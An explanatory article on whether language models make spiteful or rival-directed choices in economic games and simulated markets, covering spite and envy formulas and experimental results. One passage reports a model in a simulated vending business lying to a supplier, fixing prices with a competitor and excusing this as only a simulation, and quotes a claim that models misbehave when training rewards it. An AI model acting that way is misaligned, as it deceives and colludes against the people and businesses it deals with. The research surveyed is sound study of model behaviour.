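# Spiteful and rival-directed choices by language models in economic games and simulated markets

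## What counts as a spiteful choice

In economics, a player makes a spiteful choice when it lowers both another player's payoff and their own, with no later gain to make up for the loss. Economists and psychologists have studied such choices in people for decades, mostly through short games with small sums at stake. Researchers now run the same games with large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and also have these models manage simulated firms alongside competitors. In both settings a model can make choices that hurt another player, and whether those choices are spiteful depends on what they cost the model and what its instructions asked for.

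The wider term "rival-directed" covers any choice that a player makes because of its effect on a particular competitor's payoff, whether or not it lowers the player's own. A shop that cuts its prices to win customers usually hurts the shop next door, but only as a side effect. If the owner chooses the price because of its effect on the neighbour, the choice is rival-directed. It is spiteful only if the shop also loses money by it and no later gain makes up the loss.

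### How a language model plays

The "player" in these experiments is a model together with a text prompt. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, describe a typical arrangement. The system prompt gives the rules and the answer format, and the user prompt gives the particular turn, for instance an offer of $4 out of $10. The experimenters then read the model's choice from the text it returns. Since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, Ross and colleagues run each prompt repeatedly, usually 100 times, and study the spread of answers. Before that, they check that the model can work out what each player would receive, and they exclude models that fail. This check is important for studying spite because a model that misreads the payoffs can destroy someone's money by mistake.

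The payoffs are usually numbers in the prompt, not real money. A "cost" is therefore a loss under the rules of the game, and a "motive" is shorthand for a pattern of choices. The method does not require the model to feel anything.

### Five motives for lowering someone's payoff

Plain spite is the least conditional motive, because it doesn't depend on who is ahead or whether the other person has behaved well. Fehr and Schmidt (2006), in *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism*, a survey of experiments on people, define a spiteful person as one who always places a negative value on the payoffs of the people in their comparison group.

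*The geometry of distributional preferences and a non-parametric identification approach* (Kerschbamer, 2015) classifies people by their attitude to another person's gains when they are behind that person and when they are ahead. Spiteful people dislike the other's gains in both positions. Envious people dislike those gains when behind and are indifferent to them when ahead. Inequality-averse people also dislike the gains when behind, but when ahead they would like the other person to have more.

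A player may also care about relative payoff, which is their own payoff minus the other player's. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2005), in *Driving Forces Behind Informal Sanctions*, treat the wish to increase this difference as a special form of spite. Evolutionary biology has a similar idea. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) quotes a definition of spite, after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, as willingness "to harm oneself in order to harm another more". The harm to the other must be greater because a player who loses as much as the victim does not improve their relative payoff.

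Punishment is a response to something the other player did, but sources disagree about where it ends and spite begins. In *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*, Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2024) treat punishment as harm meant to change the target's future behaviour, and spite as harm done for its own sake. Fehr and Schmidt describe people who answer hostile acts with hostility even in a single encounter, where they can expect no future benefit. Someone who pays to hurt a cheat they will never meet again therefore looks spiteful on the first account but is reciprocating on the second. It is safer for experimenters to define costly punishment by observable behaviour, as paying to reduce the payoff of someone whose earlier conduct the player has seen.

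Finally, a person or firm may harm a rival for later gain. A firm engages in predation when it sells at a loss until its competitor closes and then raises its prices. It gives up profit now and hurts a rival, as a spiteful firm would, but it does so to make money later. Fehr and Schmidt draw the same distinction for retaliation in repeated dealings, which can be a self-interested way to secure better treatment later. Watson and colleagues point out that it is hard to show that an apparently spiteful act could never benefit the person who commits it. In their experiment, they told participants that the decision was one-off and that the other person could not respond.

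### Two formulas

Economists write such motives as utility functions, formulas that give each outcome a score and suppose that the player picks the highest. Let x be a player's own payoff and y the other player's. Linear spite is then

U = x − s·y

where s, the spite weight, measures how much the player minds each unit the other receives. At s = 0 the player is purely selfish. At s = 1 the formula becomes x − y, and the player maximises relative payoff. Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, uses a formula of this linear kind, in which a positive weight on the other's payoff means altruism and a negative one means spite. He keeps the weight strictly between −1 and 1, so that nobody cares more about an opponent's money than about their own. His full version also lets the weight shift with the opponent's character: even a mildly altruistic player can turn hostile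 towards someone they believe to be spiteful.

The other formula comes from Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, which appeared in 1999:

U = x − α·max(y − x, 0) − β·max(x − y, 0)

α (alpha) is the utility a player loses for each unit they are behind, and β (beta) is the utility they lose for each unit they are ahead. Later work, including Ross and colleagues and *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026), calls these the envy and guilt parameters. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0 and below 1, and that α is at least as large as β, so being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead by the same amount. They do not explain why a person has particular values of α and β. A positive α may reflect a dislike of inequality itself or a wish to punish the bad intentions that an unequal outcome seems to reveal.

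The floor under β excludes anyone who enjoys being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt think such people exist, but leave them out because they have almost no effect on equilibrium behaviour in the games the paper analyses. A test for spite, however, is meant to identify these people. Without the floor, linear spite with any s below 1 ranks outcomes exactly as the second formula does with α = s/(1 − s) and β = −s/(1 − s). A spiteful player thus dislikes each unit of deficit as much as they enjoy each unit of lead.

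### Paying 1 to destroy 5

In a money-burning game, a player can pay to destroy part of another player's money but gains nothing from doing so. For example, a player might pay 1 unit to destroy 5 of the other player's. Zizzo and Oswald (2001) ran an early version in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, and most subjects burned some of the other players' money.

If both players start with 10 and one gives up 1 to burn 5 of the other's, the payoffs go from (10, 10) to (9, 5). Under linear spite, the burner loses 1 and gains 5s, so burning is worthwhile when s is above 0.2. Under the Fehr-Schmidt formula, the burner's score falls from 10 to 9 − 4β. This is a loss when β is at least 0, so an inequality-averse player never burns from an equal start, whatever the value of α.

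If the other player starts at 14 instead, burning moves the payoffs from (10, 14) to (9, 9). The spiteful player faces the same sum as before, −1 + 5s, and burns again. But the Fehr-Schmidt score now rises from 10 − 4α to 9 whenever α is above 0.25, so the envious player burns too. (This threshold is equivalent to s = 0.2, since α = s/(1 − s).) Of the two starts, only the equal one lets an experiment distinguish the spiteful player from the envious one.

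| Motive | From (10, 10) | From (10, 14) | What would stop the burning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spite, s above 0.2 | Burns | Burns | A high enough price |
| Relative payoff, s = 1 | Burns | Burns | A price of 1 for 1 or worse |
| Envy, α above 0.25, β not negative | Does not burn | Burns | Removing the other's lead |
| Punishing conduct | Burns only after an offence | Burns only after an offence | No offence to answer |
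| Later profit | Burns only if it pays later | Burns only if it pays later | Making this the last round |

Both starts are needed to show that a player's hostility is general. Kerschbamer lists, for completeness, a "kick-down" type who resents the gains of those with less and is indifferent to those with more. Such a player could burn at the equal start, (10, 10), because doing so puts the other behind, but would not burn at (10, 14).

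It can also be unclear who is ahead. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) used the same price of 1 for 5 with human participants. Each could spend up to 40 tokens to destroy the 100-token bonus of a stranger who had earlier done a counting task, in some cases with a language model's help. The participant is far behind on those figures, but ahead once the fixed fees are added, with the equivalent of 265 tokens against the stranger's 200. Envy therefore predicts destroying the bonus if the fees are ignored, but not if they are counted. A stranger's use of a model also gives participants a further reason to punish.

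Changing the price of harming others gives more information about motive. A player with spite weight s will pay 1 only to destroy more than 1/s. When destroying 1 costs 1, a player with a weight of 1 or less therefore has no reason to burn. Neither does an inequality-averse player, since the gap stays the same. Falk and colleagues varied the price in a three-person prisoner's dilemma, where each player earns more by defecting but all would earn more if all cooperated. Players could then pay to reduce one another's earnings. When a token removed 2.5 tokens or more, 34% of defectors paid to hurt cooperators, who had only helped them. When a token removed only one, just 1 of 46 defectors paid to hurt anyone, while 28 of 47 cooperators still paid to hurt defectors. That so many cooperators still paid is good evidence of retaliation. Falk and colleagues conclude that the defectors wanted to widen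 the gap. The results fit that explanation, but they also fit ordinary linear spite with a weight somewhat below 1, since such a player would stop paying at the higher price.

At the other extreme, *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness* (Kimbrough and Reiss, 2012) studied harm that costs the chooser nothing. Such harm can be rival-directed, but it is weaker evidence of a motive because a selfish player is indifferent between causing it and not causing it. The player may therefore cause it on a whim or through a misreading.

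To separate punishment from envy, an experiment has to vary what happened earlier in the game. In one experiment that Fehr and Schmidt review, a player could take money from another, who could then pay to reduce the taker's income. In some rounds, a random device made the first choice. Victims paid more to reduce the taker's income when a person had chosen to take the money, but some paid even when the device had chosen, so both the taker's conduct and the outcome itself mattered. *Egalitarian motives in humans* (2007) describes a game in which players had no cooperative behaviour to reinforce. People still paid to change others' incomes, and inequality strongly influenced how often and by how much.

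Whether a choice counts as spiteful also depends on the other options available. Many experiments on spite let people either burn or do nothing, and Watson and colleagues suspect that some participants burn because it is the only interesting thing to do. Their own experiment used a slider that let participants take points away or give them. The same concern applies to a language model whose prompt describes a single special action and how to use it.

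### A described contest and an assigned goal

The discussion so far assumes that the weight on the other's payoff comes from the player, but with a language model it can come from the prompt. A prompt that tells the model to finish ahead of the other player expresses the case s = 1 in words. From (10, 10), burning turns a tie into a lead of 4, so it is the correct choice under that goal. A model that burns here is following an instruction, and we can't tell from its choice what it would have done without one. If the prompt instead tells the model to earn as much as it can for itself, burning is a mistake under the stated goal and needs another explanation. Some goals are ambiguous. "Earn the most" can mean earning as much as possible or earning more than anyone else, and the two readings lead to opposite choices in the burning game.

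Attitudes can also come from the prompt. In one part of their study, Ross and colleagues told a model to be averse to risk or to losses. This tests whether a model can adopt an attitude when instructed, not which attitude it shows without instruction.

Competitive framing is a subtler case, in which the prompt calls the game a contest or the other player a rival but sets no goal and leaves the payoffs unchanged. Experimenters who work with people have long been wary of such words. Falk and colleagues used "deduction points" in their instructions to avoid the word "punishment", and Kerschbamer argues that experimenters can cleanly identify attitudes to others' payoffs only in a neutral frame. Both formulas above depend only on payoffs, so changing a label does not change their results. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) groups these formulas with other outcome-based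 models and, as its title indicates, looks beyond them to preferences that respond to language.

If a model destroys more of another player's earnings when the prompt calls that player a "rival", there are at least two possible explanations. The word may have changed how much weight the model gives to the other player's payoff, or the model may have taken it as a hint that the task is to win. Comparing prompts with and without the word cannot distinguish between these explanations. It would help to keep the word "rival" and explicitly instruct the model to maximise its own earnings, so that it does not have to infer the goal. If it still harmed the other player, that harm would be much harder to attribute to obedience.

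## Three readings of how language models treat rivals

Researchers disagree about why language models sometimes harm other players in economic games and simulated markets. Some think models have competitive dispositions of their own. Others think models are mostly fair or mostly self-interested, and seldom harm anyone for its own sake. A third group doubts that the choices reflect any attitude toward rivals, because the choices change with the wording, the assigned goal and the answer format. Few researchers hold only one of these views, and several findings support more than one.

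### Competitive dispositions

A disposition here is a tendency that a model brings to the game from its training rather than from the prompt. It may stay hidden until something triggers it. In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) argue that comparison with a peer is such a trigger. They asked models to choose among point allocations for themselves and another model, and to answer envy questionnaires adapted from psychology. Models mostly denied envy when asked directly, but several changed their choices after learning that a peer was ahead or had received more credit, which Ramamoorthy and colleagues take to suggest "a drive to stay ahead". They also describe "some models sacrificing personal gain to reduce a peer's advantage".

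The best argument for this view is that models respond differently to the same prompt, when they should respond in much the same way if the prompt alone produced the harm. Ramamoorthy and colleagues found that one model became more destructive as the game went on while another kept choosing cooperatively, and that these patterns persisted when the payoffs changed. However, the wording of the game stayed the same, so this does not show that the patterns would persist if the game were described differently. In the questionnaires, where the setting did vary, Ramamoorthy and colleagues call the models' responses "highly context-sensitive".

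Andon Labs, a company that tests models by having them run simulated businesses, suggests that such dispositions might come from training. In *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a post about Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, the company writes that models "want to do bad behavior if their training environment rewards them for it". It adds that models seem reluctant to think of themselves as bad, and so find excuses. On this account, training that rewards results also strengthens any misconduct that helped produce them, and the model carries the habit into new tasks.

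Andon Labs supports the first view only in part, because most of the misconduct it describes was meant to make money. Lying to a supplier about a competitor's quote is dishonest but not aimed at a rival, and fixing prices with a competitor usually helps that competitor. Fable 5 also planned to turn one competitor into a dependent wholesale customer whose prices it could dictate. That plan was rival-directed but not spiteful, since the model expected to profit. Andon Labs also reports that Fable 5 often excused its conduct by reasoning that it was in a simulation. A model may treat rivals more harshly if it thinks they are not real.

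### Fairness and self-interest

The second reading starts from results in the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum and the other cannot reduce the divider's share. A spiteful player and a selfish player would both keep everything. In *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Federal Reserve and Stanford University, most of the models offered something much closer to an even split, which is good evidence that they are not generally spiteful. Cook and colleagues write that models "don't actually want anything", but that their choices follow a pattern economists would call inequality aversion.

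Other models are less generous, but a player can be selfish without being hostile. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The reasoning models cooperated less (the "calculated greed" of the title), but Li and Shirado conclude that the reasoning model "does not make explicitly offensive decisions toward others". OpenAI's o1 gave less to other players and was less willing to pay to punish those who had failed to cooperate. Self-interest explains both changes, whereas spite would explain only the first. With some other developers' models, the reasoning model punished less than the ordinary one in one game but more in another.

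Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, extends the comparison to many more models and games. The models played competitive games in similar ways, close to the theoretical benchmarks, but differed enormously in how much they cooperated. One of the competitive games was a Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so a bidder who cares only about their own profit should bid exactly what the item is worth to them. A spiteful bidder has a reason to bid more, because a losing bid can raise the price the winner pays. Affonso reports that models bid close to what the item was worth to them, which counts against a general wish to hurt competitors.

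On this view, even the least cooperative models need not be hostile. A player who defects in a prisoner's dilemma earns more by doing so, and the other player's loss is a side effect. The view still allows that models have dispositions, since Affonso describes "strategic personalities" that vary by developer and shift between model generations. But the dispositions that vary most concern whether to help other players, not whether to give up some of one's own payoff to harm them.

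The games offer few chances to be spiteful, which weakens this evidence. A divider in the dictator game can withhold money from the other player but can't pay to destroy it, and Li and Shirado's punishment games concern players who have already behaved badly. Unprovoked harm could look rare in such studies only because models had little opportunity to commit it.

### Wording, goals and format

The third view questions whether these experiments measure attitudes at all. Its main test is to change the story around a game while keeping the players' options and payoffs the same. A player with a fixed spite weight, or with fixed levels of envy and guilt, should choose the same way in every version. In *Same Game, Different Story*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) reanalysed published results for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all now old models. The models usually cooperated more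 when a game was set in a conversation between friends than when the same game was set in a business meeting. A hostile choice in a game described as a contest may therefore be due more to the description than to the model's attitude towards rivals.

Less obvious features of a prompt also affect models' choices. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) reports that cooperation changed with the formatting of a persona description, even when the content stayed the same. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), adding explicit payoffs to a realistic scenario made models' choices more self-interested. Cook and colleagues, whose results are the main evidence that models are fair-minded, found that the models kept more for themselves when the prompt disguised the social side of the task, for instance by presenting it as a currency exchange.

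The answer format raises a similar problem. Social value orientation is a psychological measure of how a person weighs their own outcomes against someone else's. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) found that a model's score depended on whether the prompt asked it to choose for itself or to predict what others would prefer. It also found signs that the order of the options affected the answers.

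Instructing a model to adopt an attitude also does not reliably produce that attitude. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that, at very small stakes in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, models cooperated more when given a selfish persona than when given a cooperative one. At larger stakes, some of the models did the reverse. The paper concludes that measures of cooperation "should not be treated as fixed model traits".

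Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, suggests why models might behave this way. Level-k theory ranks players by how many steps they reason about one another. A level-1 player responds to people who choose naively, a level-2 player responds to level-1 players, and so on. Teo calls models "static, category-retrieved level-k players", meaning that a model recognises the type of game, retrieves the depth of reasoning that its training associates with that type, and keeps to it without working out what has changed from round to round.

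If Teo's idea extends to rivals, a model hurts an opponent because it has learned that people play contests this way. That extension is plausible but goes beyond the evidence. Teo's test concerned whether models knew that a game had a fixed end, and it used one family of open models. Competitive wording had no overall effect on contributions to a common pot, although the larger models contributed less under it.

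There is also evidence that some behaviour persists when a game is reworded. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) recast a game about contributing to a common pot as a community project. The cooperative model still cooperated and the model that had tended to defect still did so, though the reworded version ran only once. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out a more demanding design, with dozens of rewrites of each game, which can show whether a tendency appears under most descriptions or only a few.

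A model whose choices change with the wording of a prompt may still have an attitude to rivals. If it harmed other players whenever the prompt called them rivals, and never otherwise, it would have a stable but conditional tendency. Inconsistency would weaken this argument, and *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* found some. The same change in payoffs often moved different models in opposite directions. Stable choices are not conclusive either. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues point out that a model can give the same answer to every version of a game because it is ignoring the game.

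### Where the readings are compatible

Models could be both fair-minded and envious, since the Fehr-Schmidt formula allows both traits in the same player. In the earlier money-burning example, a player with an envy parameter α above 0.25 burned a richer player's money. The guilt parameter β did not affect the choice because the burner was never ahead.

In a dictator game, the same player divides a sum of money with another player. Each unit given away costs the player 1 and narrows their lead by 2, so a player with β above 0.5 gives away half. A player with β above 0.5 and α above 0.25 would both share equally in this game and destroy a richer player's money in a money-burning game.

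The estimates from Cook and colleagues suggest that this is a real possibility. Taken literally, every envy parameter they report is high enough for the model to burn when it has 10 and the other player has 14, but I would not take them that literally.

There are two reasons to treat these estimates with caution. All but one of the guilt parameters are above 1, the maximum Fehr and Schmidt assume. A player with that much guilt would throw away their own money just to reduce a lead. The envy estimates depend on how rarely models offered more than half, but a selfish player would also avoid such offers. The burning is therefore still a prediction, which a money-burning game could test.

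Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta, appears in both lines of research. Cook and colleagues estimate that it is the most envious of the models they fitted and has almost no guilt, while Ramamoorthy and colleagues describe it as a "destructive envious agent". This agreement is suggestive because the two groups used different games. But a dictator game can't show whether a model that keeps nearly everything is selfish, envious or spiteful. Cook and colleagues also report their parameters as logarithms, which exist only for positive numbers, so their estimates can't represent a player who enjoys being ahead.

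Self-interest and competitive dispositions can also produce the same conduct in a simulated market, such as undercutting a competitor. Andon Labs and Affonso both trace models' conduct to training, but training could produce either motive. The answer may also differ between models. The studies mostly cover different models from different years, and Affonso found that cooperation fell across successive OpenAI models while it rose across Google's.

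### What divides them

The readings differ on why a model refuses an unfair offer in an ultimatum game. A model that only maximised its payoff would accept. Refusing costs the model money and costs the proposer more, so it could be spite, but a dislike of inequality would lead to the same choice. The model may also be repeating material about the game from its training data. When Cook and colleagues asked models to explain their offers, some cited the research literature.

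If models destroyed the money of players who had done nothing to them, even when both sides started with equal amounts and the wording was neutral, their behavior would be hard to explain by fairness or self-interest alone.

Whom a model pays to punish is a clue to its motive. Fair-minded players should punish those who contribute little to a common pot, and purely self-interested players should punish nobody if doing so can bring no later benefit. Antisocial punishment, which targets generous contributors, would fit a wish to get ahead of others much better, provided the model has understood the rules.

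The readings also differ over what competitive wording changes: the model's attitude to the other player, or only its idea of the task.

Finally, do simulated firms ever give up profit to hurt a rival, with no prospect of earning it back?

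## Refusing unfair offers in ultimatum games

In an ultimatum game, a proposer offers a way to split a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects the offer, neither player gets anything. A responder who cares only about money should therefore accept any positive offer, and a proposer who expects this should offer as little as possible.

*Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) summarises decades of experiments with people, in which proposers offered around 40% of the pot on average and responders often rejected offers below 20%. *Simulating Human Strategic Behavior* (2024) cites a rejection rate of about 90% when the offer is only a tenth of the pot. Polachek and colleagues also describe an experiment in Northeast India with pots of 20 to 20,000 rupees, the largest worth roughly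 1,600 hours of local wages. Responders rejected low offers less often when the pot was bigger.

A refusal may come from spite, but also from envy or a sense of fairness.

### Two out of ten

Suppose the proposer offers 2 out of 10 and keeps 8. A responder who rejects gives up 2 to destroy the proposer's 8. Under linear spite, accepting is worth 2 − 8s and rejecting is worth 0, so the responder rejects when s is above 0.25. Under the Fehr-Schmidt formula, accepting leaves the responder 6 behind and is worth 2 − 6α, so the responder rejects when α is above 1/3.

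An experimenter could collect a responder's answers to every possible split and still not know whether the responder was spiteful or envious. For an offer of x out of 10, where x is less than 5, the spiteful responder rejects when s is above x/(10 − x) and the envious one when α is above x/(10 − 2x). These conditions are equivalent when α = s/(1 − s). Every spiteful responder with a weight below 1 therefore has an envious counterpart who gives the same answer to every low offer, and both accept any offer of half or more.

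We can learn more from acceptance. A responder who accepts 2 out of 10 has a spite weight of at most 0.25, and one who accepts 1 out of 10 has a weight of at most 1/9, if they choose consistently and understand the game.

Some people may also refuse unfair offers on principle. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) models responders who consider what would happen if everyone acted as they do, and who dislike demanding more from a proposer than they would offer in that role. If so, the lowest offer a responder accepts should be related to the offers they make as proposers.

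### Early language models

The first experiments tested whether a model could imitate people. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) gave models short scenarios, such as Mr. Wagner offering Ms. Huang $4 out of $10, and had them complete a sentence about what Ms. Huang decided. They used 10,000 pairs of names and every whole-dollar offer from $0 to $10. The largest model they tried in this game, from the GPT-3 era, closely matched human acceptance rates. Smaller models accepted all offers at about the same rate, so their refusals did not depend on how unfair the offer was.

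Even the largest model responded to the players' genders, which should not matter. In its simulations, men accepted $2 offers from women about 60% of the time, while women accepted the same offers from men about 20% of the time. No spite weight or envy parameter can explain that difference, because the payoffs were identical.

Ross and colleagues had the models themselves play the game, as proposer and as responder. Six of the nine models passed the payoff check. Most of these six accepted lower offers than people do, which made their envy parameters lower than people's, but their guilt parameters were higher.

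The exception was Llama 2 13B, which rejected every offer. Its estimated envy parameter was so large that Ross and colleagues left it off their chart. Envy is a poor explanation, though, because an envious player accepts an equal split however high α is. A spiteful player refuses an equal split only if s is above 1, and refuses an offer of 9 out of 10 only if s is above 9. A fixed tendency to answer "reject" is a more likely explanation, even though the model had passed the arithmetic check.

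### What newer models accept

*How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) provides the fullest evidence on newer models as responders. Araujo and Uhlig tested six models, none of them its developer's strongest, with pots of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. Each model stated the lowest share it would accept from a human or AI proposer, either for itself or for a human it was advising. Araujo and Uhlig planned 50 repetitions of each combination and discarded incomplete or inconsistent answers. The models also made offers.

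The table gives their averages. Its last two columns show the spite weight or envy parameter that would produce each minimum, calculated with the formulas above.

| Model | Average offer | Lowest share accepted | Equivalent s | Equivalent α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% | 0.13 | 0.15 |
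| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | 16.5% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% | 0.57 | 1.32 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% | 0.88 | 7.1 |

On these averages, only the two smallest models would refuse 2 out of 10. GPT-5 mini would accept almost any offer, so spite and envy can have very little effect on its choices. Mistral's equivalent envy parameter of 7 is implausible, and a rule of thumb that shares should be equal explains its answers better.

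The smallest share a model would accept varied with the size of the pot, which the averages don't show. With $10 to divide, DeepSeek's minimum was about 24% and Gemma's was about 20%, so DeepSeek would typically reject $2. Both minimums fell by roughly 6 percentage points each time the pot grew tenfold. People also accept smaller shares as stakes rise, but neither formula predicts this, since multiplying both payoffs by ten doesn't change which option scores higher. Llama 3.3's minimum rose slightly as the pot grew.

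The type of opponent also affected demands, but in no consistent direction. When playing for itself, Llama 3.2 demanded about 43 percentage points more from a human proposer than from an AI, while Llama 3.3 demanded about 25 points less. A general hostility towards humans, or towards other AI systems, would not explain opposite results in two models from the same developer.

These results don't fit well with *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), which summarises earlier work as showing that models reject low offers unless told to act as purely rational maximisers. Araujo and Uhlig gave no such instruction, yet most of their models would accept small shares. However, they asked the models to state a minimum, and a model might respond differently to an actual offer.

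Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, used actual offers, with pots of 2 to 10. Google's older Gemma-7B accepted almost any positive amount, but the paper estimates its envy parameter, α, at about 0.45, which would have made it refuse 2 out of 10. The choices are better evidence than the estimate here, because when a responder accepts the smallest offer available, its choices show only that α is below some limit.

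### Proposers who give too much

A spiteful proposer would offer the least that the responder is likely to accept, because every extra unit helps the other player. Two of the models Araujo and Uhlig tested offered more than 60% of the stake on average, which would leave them well behind if the responder accepted. Llama 3.3 was the most extreme, offering nearly everything when it played for itself against another AI.

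Araujo and Uhlig estimated how much of the attainable payoff each proposer gave up. They assumed that a human responder would accept 25%, and that an AI responder would accept the average minimum that the same model had stated. By this measure, Llama 3.3 lost 96% of what it could have earned against another AI. GPT-5 mini lost only 8% against another AI but 60% against a human. A high loss does not necessarily indicate generosity, because a rejected offer counts as a total loss. Llama 3.3 gave the money away, whereas GPT-5 mini often offered humans less than the assumed 25%.

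Rejection is often the main risk in the models' explanations. In one, Mistral suggested keeping $1 and giving away $9 to make acceptance more likely. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that training on human feedback, which rewards helpful and polite answers, has made some models too generous, but they did not test this by comparing versions of a model with and without that training.

The risk of rejection by a spiteful or indignant responder does not raise every model's offers. Polachek and colleagues compared ten models as proposers in the ultimatum game and in the dictator game, where the other player cannot refuse. Each model answered 150 times under each combination of game, stakes and starting wealth. Five of the ten, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, generally offered more when the other player could refuse, as people do. The other five, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave more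 in the dictator game.

### Estimating envy without any refusals

The Federal Reserve study by Cook and colleagues uses a dictator game, so it has no refusals to analyse and its envy parameters come from offers. In this version of the game, the second player can say no, but the first player then keeps the whole pot.

The researchers varied the size of the pot, whether the prompt asked for an explanation, and whether the model advised the first player or played as that person. To check the models' understanding, they added a "pie game" in which the second player chooses which of the two shares to take. An equal split is the best choice in this game for both a selfish and a fair first player, and the models' offers clustered around it.

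To estimate the parameters, Cook and colleagues assumed that a model usually picks the offer with the highest Fehr-Schmidt score but sometimes departs at random. They then chose the values of envy, guilt and randomness that made the observed offers most likely. Converted from logarithms, the envy parameters run from about 1.1 to 3.3. Most of the guilt parameters lie between 1.5 and 3.7, but Llama 4 Maverick's is only about 0.17. Cook and colleagues cite a review of human experiments in which both parameters are typically between 0.4 and 0.5. Gemma 3 has no estimate because it always offered zero.

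If the envy estimates applied to the ultimatum game, even the least envious model would refuse anything below about 34% of the pot, and the most envious would refuse anything below 43%. Most of the models in Araujo and Uhlig's study would accept much less. The two studies mostly cover different models, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but the difference is a reason not to predict refusals from a model's generosity.

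The model's role had a large effect on its offers. Llama 4 Scout offered about 1% when advising the first player and about 45% when playing as that person, and two Mistral models also offered much more as players than as advisers. Similarly, Llama 3.3 offered 72 percentage points less when advising a human in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment. The offers these models make as players are therefore a poor guide to what they would recommend to a user.

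Cook and colleagues also tried to change the models' behaviour in three ways, first by disguising the game. In one version, a currency trader could offer a buyer a discount on a position worth $100,000, and would receive the full value if the buyer refused. The payoffs matched those of the dictator game, but offers generally moved towards zero as the setting became more anonymous and less like sharing. Both Llama 4 models offered exactly zero in the currency versions.

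Assigning the model a persona had less effect. Gemma 3 often gave more when playing as an invented person, particularly one without a background in business, education or science. But personas explained little of the variation in other models' offers.

Their third method, control vectors, changes the model's internal activity directly. Cook and colleagues ran each model on pairs of currency-trading prompts that were identical except for a phrase, such as "rationally optimizing agent" in one and "fair and equitable agent" in the other. They recorded the difference in activity between the two prompts, then added a multiple of it to the model's activity while it played the ordinary dictator game. Offers moved towards zero when they steered the model in the "rational" direction and towards half in the "fair" direction. At extreme strengths, even Gemma 3 began to share equally.

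The experiment shows that researchers can make a model act more or less fairly by changing its internals, at least in this game. Like any dictator game, it can't show whether spite underlies the model's choices.

### Sadness and disgust

Inducing an emotion in a model can also make it refuse more often, even when the offer stays the same. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3, a small reasoning model with 4 billion parameters, respond to splits that ranged from slightly to highly unfair. They induced emotions either by describing a feeling in the prompt or by adding a vector to the model's internal activity, much as Cook and colleagues did. Qwen3 rejected unfair offers more often under sadness and disgust, as people had in earlier studies.

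Sadness is not hostility towards the proposer, so this is weak evidence of spite. The two methods also test different things. Across their experiments, Tak and colleagues found that emotional prompts had strong and often exaggerated effects on the model's choices, while its reasoning remained unemotional. In a gambling example, the model's reasoning was that the user wanted it to show fear, so it should avoid the gamble. A model that rejects an offer for a reason like this is following an instruction. The vectors had smaller and less reliable effects, but they made the reasoning itself emotional.

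Tak and colleagues estimated preferences only for reasoning models, because the other models they tested too often broke basic rules of consistent choice, such as the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. A model that breaks these rules has no stable spite weight to estimate, whether it accepts or rejects low offers.

### Controls that separate the motives

Drawing the offer at random can separate a dislike of the outcome from anger at the proposer. If a computer picks an offer of 2 out of 10, spiteful and envious responders should refuse it as often as if the proposer had chosen it, since the payoffs are the same. Responders who want to punish greed should accept, since the proposer has done nothing wrong. No published study appears to have run this version with language models.

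Another control is the impunity game, in which the proposer keeps their share even if the responder refuses. If the responder rejects 2 out of 10, the proposer still keeps 8 and the responder gets nothing. A spiteful responder has no reason to refuse, because their score is 2 − 8s if they accept and −8s if they refuse. Refusing would also leave an envious responder worse off, since the gap would widen from 6 to 8. A refusal must therefore come from something else, such as pride or a wish to protest.

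Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023), in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models on a version in which the proposer keeps their share even if the receiver rejects the offer. They chose it because they wanted realistic stories about dividing things and found it very hard to explain convincingly why the proposer would lose their share too. The models had to recommend whether the receiver should accept. Among models trained to follow instructions, the larger ones recommended rejecting stingy offers more often, even though this did not change the proposer's payoff.

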